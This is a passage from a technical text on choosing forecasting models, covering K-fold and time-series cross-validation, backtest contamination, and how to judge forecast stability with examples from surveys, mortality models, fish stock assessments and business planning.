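Repeating five-fold cross-validation ten times takes 50 fits and lowers the variance by only about 4%. Even leave-one-out has a standard deviation of 0.34, about a third of the quantity it estimates. Once K is at least 5, the choice of K matters much less here than having only 20 observations.

The table also goes against the common belief that leave-one-out has high variance because its training sets overlap almost completely. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a practical guide, still lists potentially high variance as a drawback of leave-one-out. O'Connell and Speiser call the overlap argument misleading. In K-fold, every observation is tested once and has the same total weight in training, whatever K is. They prove that the main part of the variance, which is proportional to 1/n, is therefore the same for every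 K, and that leave-one-out usually has the lowest variance once the smaller terms are included.

Their proof that K hardly matters assumes independent observations, errors with finite variance, and a model on which pairs of observations have little joint effect beyond their separate effects. Least squares with p close to n violates at least the second assumption, because its average squared error is infinite.

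Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, analyse a model for which a large K is harmful. It predicts whichever of two outcomes was more common in the training data. Suppose the outcomes are fair coin flips, so the true error rate is 50%, and the sample has 10 heads and 10 tails. Leaving out a head makes tails the majority, so the model predicts tails and is wrong. Leaving out a tail makes it predict heads, which is also wrong, so the leave-one-out error rate is 100%.

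An even split happens in 17.6% of samples of 20. Because of those samples, the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate is 0.057, about 4.5 times what 20 fresh test observations would give. Nachum and colleagues prove that for any classifier that minimises its training error, the worst-case mean squared error of the K-fold estimate is at least of order √K/n. That worst case comes from a rule that a single observation can flip. Many forecasting models change smoothly with the data and behave more like the sample average.

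### Choosing K and the one-standard-error rule

There is no agreed formula for choosing K. For linear and ridge models with p near or above n, leave-one-out is the natural choice, because the shortcut makes it fast to compute and its training sets are almost as large as the full sample. For models that take long to fit, K-fold may be the only practical option. The forecaster can then check whether any candidate has a p between the size of the training sets and n, and whether the ranking changes between, say, 5 and 10 folds. Repeating K-fold removes the dependence on a single split, but it does not reduce the bias from smaller training sets. The 300 repetitions in the survey study could not have corrected that bias, or a score dominated by a few failures.

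Because the scores are noisy, some analysts use the one-standard-error rule instead of taking the model with the lowest score. They estimate the standard error of the best model's score from the spread of its errors across folds, then choose the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best. In the ten-year example, the line has a leave-one-out total of 18.65 with a standard error of 3.19, so the limit is 21.84. The only simpler candidate, a constant, scores 209, so the rule still selects the line.

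The standard error in this rule is usually too small because it treats the errors as independent, although the refitted models share most of their training data. *Model validation in machine learning* cites Bengio and Grandvalet's result that no formula based on the fold results alone estimates the variance without bias for every kind of data. O'Connell and Speiser show that the usual formula misses the variation that comes from refitting the model. In simulations, *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) found that practical estimates fell far below the true variance, especially when the test sets were small.

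The rule also requires models to be ordered from simple to complex. Ridge regression gives such an order, because a larger penalty always means a simpler model. When p > n, the number of parameters is not a reliable way to order models, because a minimum-norm fit with 200 parameters can be less flexible than least squares with 10.

Even so, a rough version of the rule would treat the 15- and 31-parameter models of the marijuana data as practically tied and select the one with 15. That model leads by 223 points on leave-one-out. If the misses are independent and roughly normal, the standard error of a total over 39 surveys is about 23% of the total. The 15-parameter model's error on its own fitting data is already 1,203 points, so the standard error is 270 or more. Werpachowska and Werpachowski preferred 31 parameters, mainly because of a 320-point lead in time-series cross-validation, which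 may also be within the noise.

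## Time-series cross-validation: testing only on later data

Leave-one-out and K-fold cross-validation mostly reward a model for filling gaps between known dates, and the model that fills gaps best may forecast badly.

### How random folds can pick the wrong model

Suppose the data follow a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus an independent random step with a variance of 1. One candidate model forecasts that every future value will equal the last observed one. The other joins the observations with straight lines and extends the final line into the future, so it fits the data exactly and has as many parameters as observations.

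When leave-one-out omits a value inside the series, the joined lines predict the midpoint of its two neighbours. The error is half the difference between two steps, which has a variance of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Repeating the last value gives an error of one step, which has a variance of 1. For a forecast past the end of the data, the extended line's error is the new step minus the previous one, which has a variance of 2.

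| Model | Average squared error, leave-one-out (inside the series) | Average squared error, one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1 | 1 |
| Join the observations | 0.5 | 2 |

Leave-one-out therefore selects the model with twice the forecast error.

Random folds can even make a model with no skill appear skilful. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, simulated 3,000 days of independent random returns and tried to predict the total return over the next 20 days. The model found the most similar pattern of returns in its training data and copied the outcome, so it fitted that data exactly. With five random folds, its predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with the outcomes, although the true correlation is zero. Totals that start one day apart share 19 of their 20 returns, and the most similar pattern often came from a neighbouring day, so the copied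 outcome often included most of the returns the model was trying to predict.

### When ordinary K-fold is still valid

An autoregression does not have this advantage, because its only predictors are earlier values. K-fold treats the series as a table in which each row holds one value and the past values that predict it, and omits rows at random. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo's *A note on the validity of cross-validation* (2018) shows that this is valid for purely autoregressive models if their errors are uncorrelated, as happens, for example, when the candidate contains a more appropriate model as a special case. R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016) extends the advice to any model whose predictors are past values of the series, including neural networks.

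Large models are more likely than small ones to meet this condition. An autoregression with too few past values leaves a pattern in its errors, so K-fold may misjudge it. But K-fold's smaller training sets are still a problem for a larger autoregression when p is close to n.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that a bias remains even with uncorrelated errors. Let yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where μᵢ is the predictable part and εᵢ the error, and let μ̃ᵢ be the prediction from a model fitted without row i. The squared leave-one-out error is

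$$(y_i-\tilde\mu_i)^2=\varepsilon_i^2+2(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i)\varepsilon_i+(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i)^2.$$

The last term measures how good the model is, and the first is the same for every candidate. The score is fair only if the middle term averages zero. In an autoregression it generally does not, because εᵢ is part of yᵢ, which is a predictor in the next row and affects every later value. The refitted coefficients therefore depend on εᵢ, although they are supposed to be independent of it.

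The bias can differ between candidate models and so change which one is selected, but it disappears in large samples. Lusompa gives no figures for its size, so the note is a reason for caution with short series but doesn't show that K-fold usually fails. The derivation assumes that omitting one row hardly changes the fit, and it excludes observations with extreme leverage. In an exact fit every leverage is 1, so the derivation does not cover an overparameterised autoregression that fits the data exactly.

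The middle term does average zero for the last row, because there is no later row through which the last row's error could affect the fit. The same reasoning applies to every forecast in time-series cross-validation.

### Blocks and gaps

A forecaster who wants to keep most of the data for training can hold out blocks of consecutive days instead of scattered dates. In Li's experiment, using five blocks of 600 days reduced the false correlation from 0.318 to 0.004, because only the days near the edge of a block still had close neighbours in the training data. Also removing the 20 days on each side of the test block from the training data reduced it to 0.000.

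Li proves that, if a series is stationary and its dependence fades with time, the possible harm from training on data later than the test date depends on how close those data are to that date, not on how many there are. The gap between training and test data should therefore be longer than the dependence lasts. When Li removed only the 2 days on either side of each test day from the training data, the false correlation was still 0.13. When Li removed 10 days on either side, it was 0.01.

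Gaps remove training data that a model with many parameters needs. If a forecaster split 39 yearly surveys into five blocks and left a gap of two years on each side of the test block, testing on a block in the middle would leave 27 surveys for training. *On tail-robust autocovariance matrix estimation for high-dimensional and potentially nonstationary time series* (2026) drops the whole neighbouring block on each side, which with five blocks would leave only two for training.

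The position of the block boundaries also matters, so *Beyond average warming* (2026) repeats the procedure with the boundaries shifted along the series. Theory for large problems lags behind practice. *Adaptive Long-Run Variance Thresholding for Sparse Covariance Estimation in High-Dimensional Time Series* (2026) uses blocks because they work reasonably well in its simulations, but offers no theoretical justification.

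Blocks and gaps deal with the similarity between neighbouring observations, but the training data for most test blocks still include later observations. If the series is drifting, the model can learn from them where it went.

### Setting up time-series cross-validation

Time-series cross-validation fits each model only to data up to a forecast origin and tests it on later data. The forecaster has to choose the first origin, the horizon, and whether each refit uses all the data up to the origin (an expanding window) or only the most recent observations (a fixed window).

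#### The first origin

An early first origin gives more forecasts to average, but the first fits use very little data. No design that trains only on earlier data avoids this trade-off. If the first test date is observation t, at most t − 1 observations come before it and at most n − t + 1 remain to be tested, so the size of the smallest training set plus the number of tested observations is at most n. Li shows that any design exceeding this limit must train on observations later than some of those it tests.

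The early fits put large models at a particular disadvantage. Suppose p independent, normally distributed predictors each have a small effect, the noise variance is 1 and n = 100. A least-squares model trained on t observations has an average excess error (squared error beyond the noise) of p/(t − p − 1). The table averages this over all one-step forecasts from an expanding window.

| First origin | Number of forecasts | Average excess error, p = 10 | Average excess error, p = 40 |
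|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 88 | 0.58 | infinite |
| 20 | 80 | 0.29 | infinite |
| 50 | 50 | 0.17 | 1.54 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| True value with all 100 observations | | 0.11 | 0.68 |

If the 10 predictors together explain a variance of 0.2, a model that ignores them has an excess error of 0.2. With all 100 observations, the larger model is clearly better. But if the first training window has only 12 or 20 observations, the smaller model has the lower time-series cross-validation error on average. A later start reduces this bias against the larger model but makes the scores noisier. The difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.2 with 50 forecasts and 0.4 with ten, while their true errors differ by only 0.09.

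The column for p = 40 shows a worse problem. An expanding window that starts below 40 observations passes through t = 40, where the double-descent peak is. A few forecasts near that point can dominate the total error, even though the final model, trained on 100 observations, is well away from the peak. A ridge penalty reduces the peak, and a first origin well above p avoids it. If p is above n, the window never reaches the peak, but each fit moves closer to it as the window grows.

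In the marijuana test, the models trained on an average of 20 surveys, about half of the data. The 31-parameter model won even though it had fewer surveys than parameters at 29 of the 37 origins, compared with 13 for the 15-parameter model. This is some evidence that the 31-parameter model's lead is not due to the test design. The models with 63 and 127 parameters had fewer surveys than parameters at every origin, so their poor scores are weak evidence about how they would do with all 39 surveys.

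Starting at 31 surveys would have left only eight forecasts. Li recommends an easier check, plotting each model's error against the number of training observations to see whether the larger model is catching up. Werpachowska and Werpachowski report only totals, so their tables don't show whether the 31-parameter model's 320-point lead came from early or late origins.

#### Expanding or fixed window

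A fixed window keeps the ratio of parameters to training observations constant, so the model never passes through the peak, though it may stay close to the peak throughout. With a window of 50 in the example above, the excess error is 0.26 for p = 10 and 4.44 for p = 40 at every origin. These figures are right only if the forecaster will also fit the final model to the last 50 observations. If the final model will use all 100, they are much too high.

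With an expanding window, results at different origins are less independent than they look, because every fit reuses the earliest data. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), a study of a Canadian ship, therefore also tried three separate blocks, each with its own training and test data. Separate blocks show whether results hold across voyages or seasons, but they leave less than a third of the data for training each model, so a model with p just below the original n becomes heavily overparameterised.

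#### Horizon and refitting

The test horizon should match the forecast the user needs. A model that is best one year ahead can be poor ten years ahead, because small errors in the trend accumulate. Longer horizons leave fewer tests. With 39 surveys and the first forecast made from survey 2, there are 37 one-year forecasts but only 28 ten-year forecasts, and most of those overlap.

Forecasters can repeat the test at several horizons to see whether the ranking of models changes. *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method* (Liu and Xu, 2026) does this in estimating how Hong Kong's income per person would have developed without the 1997 return to China. The method combines a weighted average of other economies with an extrapolation of Hong Kong's own remaining trend. Time-series cross-validation selected a mixture of the two, and the method remained the most accurate of those compared when the horizon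 changed.

Refitting has to include every step that uses the data, such as choosing a ridge penalty or picking 5 predictors out of 1,000. If the forecaster picks the predictors once from the whole series, information from later dates enters every forecast, and the test no longer measures how well the method forecasts.

The winner's curse also applies to these scores. Li estimates this bias at up to about √(2 ln N) standard deviations of the score for N candidates, or 2.4 for 20 candidates. An unbiased estimate of the winner's error requires a final stretch of data not used in the selection.

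### Held-out data can also favour a larger model

The bias towards small models comes from the early forecast origins. If the forecaster instead trains on most of the series and tests on the last part, selection is biased towards larger models. *On the selection of forecasting models* (Inoue and Kilian, 2003) shows that the probability of choosing a model with unnecessary parameters this way does not go to zero as n grows, whereas suitable information criteria find the best candidate in the long run. The paper calls the larger models over-parameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than necessary, which can still be far fewer than n.

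A small example shows why more data does not help. Let the data be independent noise around zero. One model always forecasts zero, and the other forecasts the average of the training observations, which is a useless parameter. The forecaster fits on the first w observations and tests on the remaining m without refitting. The second model wins if the test average has the same sign as the training average and is more than half its size. With normal noise, the probability of this is

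$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac12\sqrt{\frac{m}{w}}\right).$$

| Share of data used for training | Chance of selecting the useless parameter |
|---|---|
| 80% | 42% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 1% | 6% |

The chance depends only on the split, so it is the same for 100 observations as for a million. As the data grow, the useless estimate and the test differences that could reveal it shrink at the same rate. AIC's chance of the same mistake is about 16% and also does not depend on n, while BIC's falls towards zero as n grows.

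Inoue, Rossi and Jin (2013), in *Consistent Model Selection*, tested the result with refitting and a fixed window. They simulated quarterly changes in inflation and compared two models, one of which had four unnecessary coefficients. With 1,000 observations and a window of 800, time-series cross-validation selected the correct smaller model 37% of the time, compared with 99.97% for BIC. With a window of 200, it did so 99% of the time. Methods that favor small models are more likely to miss the larger one when it is correct. With 100 observations, BIC selected the correct larger model 66% of the time, compared with 85% for cross-validation with a window of 80.

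Their remedy is a window that grows more slowly than n, such as n^(3/4), which is 178 observations when n is 1,000. This makes the selection consistent, but Inoue and colleagues point out that the short window is only for selecting the model. If the relationships are constant, the final forecast should still use all the data.

Some forecasters instead choose the larger model only if its forecasts are better by a statistically significant margin. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, worry that this favors the simpler model too much. When the selection method is already consistent, adding the test gains nothing in large samples. The case for caution is stronger with 50 or 100 observations, because in their simulations a simple autoregression often forecast better than a more complex model that matched the true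 process.

These results don't justify preferring BIC when p exceeds n. The proofs assume a small, fixed number of predictors and a unique least-squares solution in every window, and an overparameterised regression meets neither condition. In the marijuana surveys, BIC selected a far larger model than time-series cross-validation did, but this doesn't contradict the theorem because its conditions don't hold there.

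### When the relationship changes

Inoue and Kilian also showed that either approach may select a model with a strictly higher forecast error than the best candidate if there is structural change that the models do not allow for. This happens because both approaches judge a model by its average past performance, and a predictor that worked for 30 years may have stopped working in the last five.

Information criteria can miss a useful predictor even when its coefficient changes gradually. Inoue and colleagues simulated a predictor whose coefficient rose steadily from −0.5 to 0.5. The coefficient averages zero over the sample, so BIC selected the model with the predictor only 1.4% of the time at n = 1,000. Time-series cross-validation with a window of 100 selected that model every time, because the coefficient is nearly constant within any 100 observations. With a window of 10, it almost never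 did, because ten observations are too few to estimate the coefficient.

The window length can therefore decide the result in real data. Inoue and colleagues forecast US inflation a year ahead from about 240 quarterly observations. Forecasts using unemployment, employment or factory capacity use were each more accurate than a simple autoregression when the window was shorter than about 80 quarters, but less accurate with longer windows. Tests for a break in the relationship gave a p-value of 0.05 or less for all 16 predictors they tried.

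The strongest argument against random folds is that the process behind a series can change over time. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes* (Schnaubelt, 2019) compared eight ways of splitting a series, using linear models, random forests and small neural networks. K-fold estimated the true forecast error most accurately on stationary series. When the process drifted, even modestly, K-fold was often the least accurate, especially when the autoregressive coefficients changed without returning to their old values. K-fold trains on data from both before and after each test date, so the training data already include the conditions the model is tested in.

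Schnaubelt found the same ranking when predicting which S&P 500 shares would beat the median the next day, using prices from 1990 to 2015. Random folds did worst, and the gap between them and the methods that test only on later data was around 10% of the estimated error. That is enough to change which model is chosen if the candidates are close. But testing on later data does not protect against a change after the last observation, such as the fall in marijuana use during the pandemic.

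### Testing on other series

A forecaster with many related series, such as the sales of thousands of products, can train one model on all of them. Another way to test such a model is to train it on the past of some series and forecast the future of others it has never seen. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, 2026) compared six versions of this test with the usual test on the last part of every series. The comparison used 10 neural network designs on 11 public collections with 5,776 series in total.

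The answer depended on whether new series would appear later. The table gives the selected models' average error on later data, as a multiple of the error of a simple seasonal forecast.

| How the forecaster selected the model | 30% of series are new | All series are familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Last part of every series | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Held-out series (six versions) | 0.857 to 0.877 | 0.859 to 0.871 |

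Testing on held-out series favors models that transfer to new series, while the usual test favors models that extend familiar ones. The differences are small, though. The simplest version, a single random split of the series, led the usual test by 0.025 when some series were new, and about 70% of that lead came from one weather collection with only 21 series. The split picked the best of the 10 designs in 12 of 33 runs, compared with 9 for the usual test, a difference that could easily be chance.

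The usual test estimated the size of the error more accurately in both settings, but it underestimated the error more often than most of the alternatives did. The test that best estimates error may not be the best one for choosing a model.

### Contaminated backtests

A backtest runs a forecasting method on past dates as if the future were unknown. Its reliability depends on giving the model only information that was available at each forecast date. Revised data can violate this condition. Inoue and colleagues used the economic figures available in January 2011, after all revisions, while a forecaster in 1985 would have had only the first estimates.

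A newer risk comes from large models pretrained on many public series, which some forecasters now start from and may never refit. If those series include the test series, the model has still been trained on the 2011 values when the forecaster moves the origin back to 2010. Holding out series does not help either, because the pretraining happened before the forecaster split the data.

A pretrained model can be wrongly selected even if it has memorised only some of the test values. Suppose it has a true error of 1.00 but reproduces 10% of the test values exactly from memory. Its backtest error is then 0.90, and it beats a model with a true error of 0.95 that has not seen the test data. Training on a closely related series, such as the same statistic for a neighbouring country, can reveal a recession or a pandemic just as well as training on the test series itself. Cerqueira and colleagues avoided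 the problem by training every network within the experiment.

The safest test uses only observations recorded after the pretraining data end, or series that were never public. The first option can leave very little to test on. If a pretrained model had been trained on the marijuana surveys through 2023, only the 2024 and 2025 surveys would remain.

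## Stability of extrapolated forecasts as a criterion

AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation estimate a model's accuracy at the observed dates, or at most one step past either end. Time-series cross-validation tests forecasts further ahead, but a short series allows few of these tests. Someone who needs a ten-year forecast therefore has little direct evidence of its accuracy. Some forecasters also ask how much the forecast would change if the data were slightly different.

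### How a long forecast multiplies parameter error

Take the ten yearly values from 12 to 24 again, and suppose the forecaster wants year 15. Different noise would have produced different coefficients, so the fitted trend has a variance at every date. With noise variance σ² and u = year − 5.5, the variance for a cubic trend is

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{10}+\frac{u^2}{82.5}+\frac{(u^2-8.25)^2}{528}+\frac{(u^3-14.65u)^2}{3088.8}\right].$$

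A straight line has only the first two terms, and a quadratic has only the first three. At year 15, u is 9.5 and the four terms are 0.10, 1.09, 12.73 and 166.99. The table gives the totals in units of σ².

| Fitted trend | Average over years 1–10 | Year 11 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.2 | 0.47 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Quadratic | 0.3 | 1.4 | 14 | 80 |
| Cubic | 0.4 | 3.8 | 181 | 2,684 |

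Each term in the formula sums to exactly 1 over the ten observed years, and AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter accounts for that much estimation error. At year 15 alone, the squared term adds 12.7.

This does not prove that AIC's penalty is too small. If the true trend is quadratic, a line misses the curvature, and the squared error from missing it grows with distance by the same factor as the variance that the quadratic term adds. So when the only choice is between a line and a quadratic, curvature that is worth including for years 1 to 10 is also worth including for year 15.

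The balance fails when a candidate adds more than one term. Suppose the true trend is a quadratic, the candidates are a line and a cubic, and the line's squared errors from the missing curvature add up to 10σ² over the ten years. With estimation error included, the total is 12σ² for the line and 4σ² for the cubic, so AIC will usually choose the cubic, which is the better model for those years. At year 15, however, the line has the smaller expected squared error, 129σ² compared with 181σ² for the cubic.

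Selection mistakes also cause larger errors the further ahead the forecast goes. If the trend really is a line and σ² is known, AIC still selects a useless squared term 16% of the time. This happens when noise has made the coefficient look large, so in those cases the term adds an average of 3.6σ² to the total squared error over the ten observed years, but 46σ² at year 15 alone. For this series, that typically shifts a forecast of 32 by about 8.

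The most serious problem is that the formula assumes the polynomial will continue to hold. A quadratic may describe ten years of data well only because any smooth curve looks like a quadratic over a short stretch.

### Three ways to test stability

#### Dropping the latest observations

The forecaster refits each model after removing the last observation, then the last two, and so on, and compares the resulting forecasts for year 15.

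| Data used | Average of past values | Line | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–6 | 16.2 | 34.2 | 45.8 | 249.0 |
| Years 1–7 | 16.7 | 32.0 | 25.1 | −9.8 |
| Years 1–8 | 17.4 | 31.8 | 27.4 | 24.7 |
| Years 1–9 | 18.2 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 55.7 |
| Years 1–10 | 18.8 | 31.9 | 30.1 | 26.4 |

On all ten years, the AIC scores of the line, quadratic and cubic are 7.9, 9.7 and 11.6, which give little indication of how unstable the cubic's forecasts are in the last column. The cubic does badly in the early rows because it fits four coefficients to six or seven points. But even the tenth observation moves its forecast by 29, compared with 4.8 for the quadratic and 1.0 for the line.

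Some revision is normal when a new observation arrives. If a model is correct, the variance of the revision equals the forecast's variance before the observation minus its variance after it. For the tenth observation, this gives a typical revision of 0.9 for the line and 24 for the cubic. Both forecasts moved about as much as expected, so the test gives no reason to reject the cubic, but ten observations barely constrain its value at year 15.

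#### Resampling the data

A forecaster can also redraw the data at random many times, refit the model each time and look at the spread of the forecasts, even if the model has no variance formula. For the polynomials, the formula directly gives the standard deviation of the forecast at year 15, which is 1.3 for the line, 4.6 for the quadratic and 16.5 for the cubic.

Werpachowska and Werpachowski built the 95% intervals for their Markov models this way, discarding the 5% of refitted trends furthest from the original fit and taking the extremes of the rest. On artificial data, the interval bounds differed by only 0.0014 on average from those found by simulating the true process. For the marijuana surveys, though, this refitting is a mild test, because the sampling error in a yearly share is far smaller than the real ups and downs that might distort a model's fit. Dropping whole years is a harder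 test because it removes some of those movements.

#### Examining the long-run limit

The third check is to run the model far past the date of interest and see whether the result is possible. If the ten values were percentages, the line would pass 100% in year 65. The line must therefore fail at some point, but that is no reason to reject it for year 15. In *Mortality Density Forecasts*, Cairns, Blake and colleagues turned such checks into explicit criteria for models of death rates, asking whether the forecasts were biologically reasonable, whether the uncertainty looked plausible at each age, and whether the results were robust to the choice of sample period.

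### Mortality models: good BIC ranks, unstable forecasts

Pension funds and insurers need death rates decades ahead, so they have compared models on stability for longer than most forecasters. The standard starting point is the Lee–Carter model of 1992. In the version that Butt and Haberman (2010) used in *A comparative study of parametric mortality projection models*, q is the probability of dying at age x in year t, and

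$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\alpha_x+\beta_x\kappa_t.$$

Here α sets the typical level at each age, κ is a single index that falls as mortality improves, and β is the sensitivity of each age to that index. The model forecasts κ as a random walk with drift, which means extending the straight line through its first and last values. A change of 1 in the last value of κ moves the forecast for 2032 by 1.5 when the data run from 1961 to 2007, and by 2.0 when they start in 1983.

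Later models add more indices, or a cohort effect, which ties mortality to year of birth. In *A Quantitative Comparison of Stochastic Mortality Models*, Cairns, Blake and colleagues compared eight models on data from England and Wales and the United States. For American men, the best model by BIC was Renshaw–Haberman, which adds a cohort effect to Lee–Carter. Its parameter estimates were not robust, so Cairns and colleagues question its suitability for forecasting. Another model, with a cohort effect and a quadratic age effect, had a worse BIC, but its parameters were stable across periods in both countries.

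Cohort effects cause trouble partly because year of birth equals calendar year minus age. A trend in one of the three can be partly rewritten as trends in the other two, which changes the fit little but may change the forecasts a great deal.

To test the forecasts directly, Butt and Haberman fitted eight models to mortality data for men aged 55 to 89 in England and Wales and computed life expectancy at ages 60, 65, 70 and 75. They then refitted every model with the last year of data moved from 1985 to 2007 in two-year steps, and again with the first year moved from 1961 to 1983 in the same steps. In a separate test, they fitted the models to 1961–1982 only and compared the forecasts with what happened up to 2007. In the table, "CBD" is the Cairns–Blake–Dowd model, which has no separate parameter for each age.

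| Model | BIC rank, 1961–2007 | Median forecast as early years are dropped | Life expectancy forecast from 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBD with cohort and quadratic age effects | 1 | Falls mildly | Too low |
| Renshaw–Haberman | 2 | Steady | Too low |
| Renshaw–Haberman, simplified | 3 | Rises mildly | Too low |
| CBD with age-dependent cohort effect | 4 | Falls mildly | Too low |
| CBD with cohort effect | 5 | Steady | Too high |
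| Lee–Carter with a second index | 6 | Falls mildly | Too low, among the two worst |
| Lee–Carter | 7 | Falls mildly | Too low |
| CBD | 8 | Falls mildly | Too low, among the two worst |

The gaps between the published AIC and BIC scores imply that these models have 94 to 218 parameters for about 1,630 death rates, so they are not overparameterised. Their forecasts can still be unstable, because they depend on the future path of one or a few yearly indices, and there are only 47 years of data.

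The two models with steady forecasts erred in opposite directions from 1982, so steadiness did not guarantee accuracy. The model with the best BIC also made the common error. The same structure had ranked below its rivals in the earlier comparison, on slightly different data, so BIC's ranking was also unstable.

The Renshaw–Haberman model did less well when Butt and Haberman dropped recent years instead of early ones. Its forecasts for age 60 were irregular, and they became less and less coherent at younger ages. When Butt and Haberman extended the study to ages 20 to 89, they left the model out, although it had ranked second on both AIC and BIC for the older men. They also omitted a model whose forecasts were inconsistent with those of all the others. That decision is harder to defend, since a model's forecasts can differ from the others because the others are wrong.

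They found that discarding early years made the prediction intervals slightly narrower for every model, even though the models had less data to learn from. An interval built from fewer past shocks can make a forecast look more certain than it is.

### Fish stocks: Mohn's rho and hindcasting

Fisheries scientists have the most developed routine for this kind of test. A stock assessment estimates the weight of spawning fish from catches and surveys, and regulators set quotas from the latest estimate. In a retrospective analysis, the scientists remove the last year of data, refit, and repeat, usually for five years. If the estimate for the final year keeps turning out too high once more data arrive, the quotas were too generous. The usual summary is Mohn's rho. With Y as the last year of data and m as the number of years removed,

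$$\rho=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y=Y-m}^{Y-1}\frac{\hat X_{y|y}-\hat X_{y|Y}}{\hat X_{y|Y}},$$

where the first estimate in the numerator uses data up to year y and the second uses all the data. A common rule of thumb accepts values between −0.15 and 0.2 for the spawning biomass of medium- and long-lived species.

For the fitted value in the last year of the ten-year series, with m = 5, rho is −0.11 for the average of past values, 0.006 for the line, −0.004 for the quadratic and −0.002 for the cubic. All four would pass. The cubic's rho is closest to zero because its revisions, though large, alternate in sign and cancel, and because rho measures revisions at the end of the data, not at year 15. Rho detects persistent revision in one direction, so a forecaster who cares about erratic long-range forecasts also needs the size of the revisions at the target date.

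A fixed interval also ignores that some models naturally produce larger revisions than others. In *Detecting significant retrospective patterns in state space fish stock assessment*, Breivik, Aldrin and colleagues (2023) replaced it with a test fitted to each case. They estimate the model on data up to five years ago, use it to simulate 1,000 possible versions of the next five years, and calculate rho for each. They treat the real rho as suspicious only if it falls outside the range covering 95% of the simulated values. They applied the test to two cod stocks with very different amounts of data, and the acceptable range depended on both the data and the complexity of the model. They also simulated eight kinds of error, such as catches reported at a third of their true size. Rho was useful for detecting errors that cause bias, but not errors in the assumed variances or correlations.

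Fisheries managers and assessors act on retrospective patterns. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Retrospective Pattern Advice Document* (2024) gives a decision tree for when to adjust an estimate, with separate reference values for species that live less or more than 15 years, and leaves unclear cases to expert judgement. Breivik and colleagues report that the assessors of Northeast Arctic cod changed the model itself, making its fishing-mortality process less flexible because this removed the retrospective pattern.

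Kell, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of stock assessment methods*, object to relying on that kind of improvement. A model can reduce its revisions by pulling the latest estimates towards older values, which lowers variance but adds bias. In the extreme case, it ignores new data. Nobody can measure the bias because the true spawning biomass is unobserved.

They propose hindcasting instead, which removes recent observations and predicts them. They test it on three models of Indian Ocean yellowfin tuna, ranging from a detailed one with four regions and quarterly steps to a simple one with annual steps and no regions. They removed only the abundance indices, which come from longline catch rates, and predicted up to three years ahead because tuna assessments usually run on a three-year cycle. This is easier than real forecasting, since the later catches and fish lengths stayed in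 the model. But it scores the models against actual observations, which retrospective analysis does not.

One measure of this skill is the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a model's average error by that of a forecast that repeats the last observed value. A score above 1 means the model does worse than repeating that value. IATTC's *Model weighting using cross validation and hindcasting*, a presentation for the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, lists it among the options but recommends scoring by likelihood, which also tests the forecasts' stated uncertainty.

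### The cost of revisions in business planning

Businesses value stable forecasts partly because revisions cost money. A manufacturer that orders materials five months ahead has to change orders, shifts and stock whenever its sales forecast changes, and planners call this nervousness. A forecast that is slightly less accurate but changes less may be cheaper to use.

How much accuracy a forecaster loses by keeping forecasts stable depends on whether the latest changes in the data are permanent. Suppose a planner can either forecast that sales will stay at the latest value or move the old forecast only halfway towards that value each month. Consider one market where every change in sales is permanent and has a variance of 1, and another where sales vary around a fixed level with a variance of 1.

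| Market | Rule | Mean squared revision | Squared error, 1 month ahead | Squared error, 5 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent changes | Full update | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Permanent changes | Half update | 0.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| Temporary changes | Full update | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Temporary changes | Half update | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

If changes are temporary, the half update is better on every measure. If they are permanent, it removes two thirds of the revisions but raises squared error by 33% one month ahead and by only 7% five months ahead. A planner with long lead times might well accept that tradeoff.

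The planner can find out which situation applies without knowing the market. For a fixed target date, the old forecast's error equals the new forecast's error plus the revision. Squaring and averaging gives

$$\text{old error}^2=\text{new error}^2+\text{revision}^2+2\,(\text{new error}\times\text{revision}),$$

with every term an average over many forecasts. If a forecast uses new information perfectly, its remaining error is unrelated to the revision and the last term is zero. The average squared revision then equals the improvement in squared error. If revisions are larger than the improvement, some of the movement is noise, and if they are smaller, the forecast is reacting too slowly. The full update in the market with temporary changes revises by 2 and improves by nothing. In the market with permanent changes, the half update revises by 0.33 while its error falls by 1 each month.

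### When a stable forecast is wrong

Stability alone would always select a constant forecast, because it never changes. The average of past values can also be misleadingly stable. In the table of year-15 forecasts, it moved by only 2.6 in total, about as little as the line, yet its final forecast of 18.8 is below each of the last five observations. Its revisions are all upwards, which reveals the problem, so forecasters should check the direction of revisions as well as their size.

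A forecast should change when a new law or a pandemic alters behaviour permanently. A model whose forecasts stay stable through such a change is adapting too slowly. Comparing revisions with improvements in accuracy will show this, but only after enough forecasts have come due. Until then, someone has to judge whether the latest observations are only a temporary deviation. Klaer et al. (2015) describe this problem in fisheries, where scientists must decide whether a stock's productivity has shifted. In their experience, the decision often rests on expert opinion, which preconceptions can influence, rather than on a systematic review of the evidence.

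Judging a model by its long-run limit has the same weakness. A forecaster who calls a limit implausible may only find it unexpected, and may then select the model that agrees with what they already believed. It helps to separate undisputed bounds, such as a share staying below 100%, from expectations, and to write the expectations down before seeing any forecasts.

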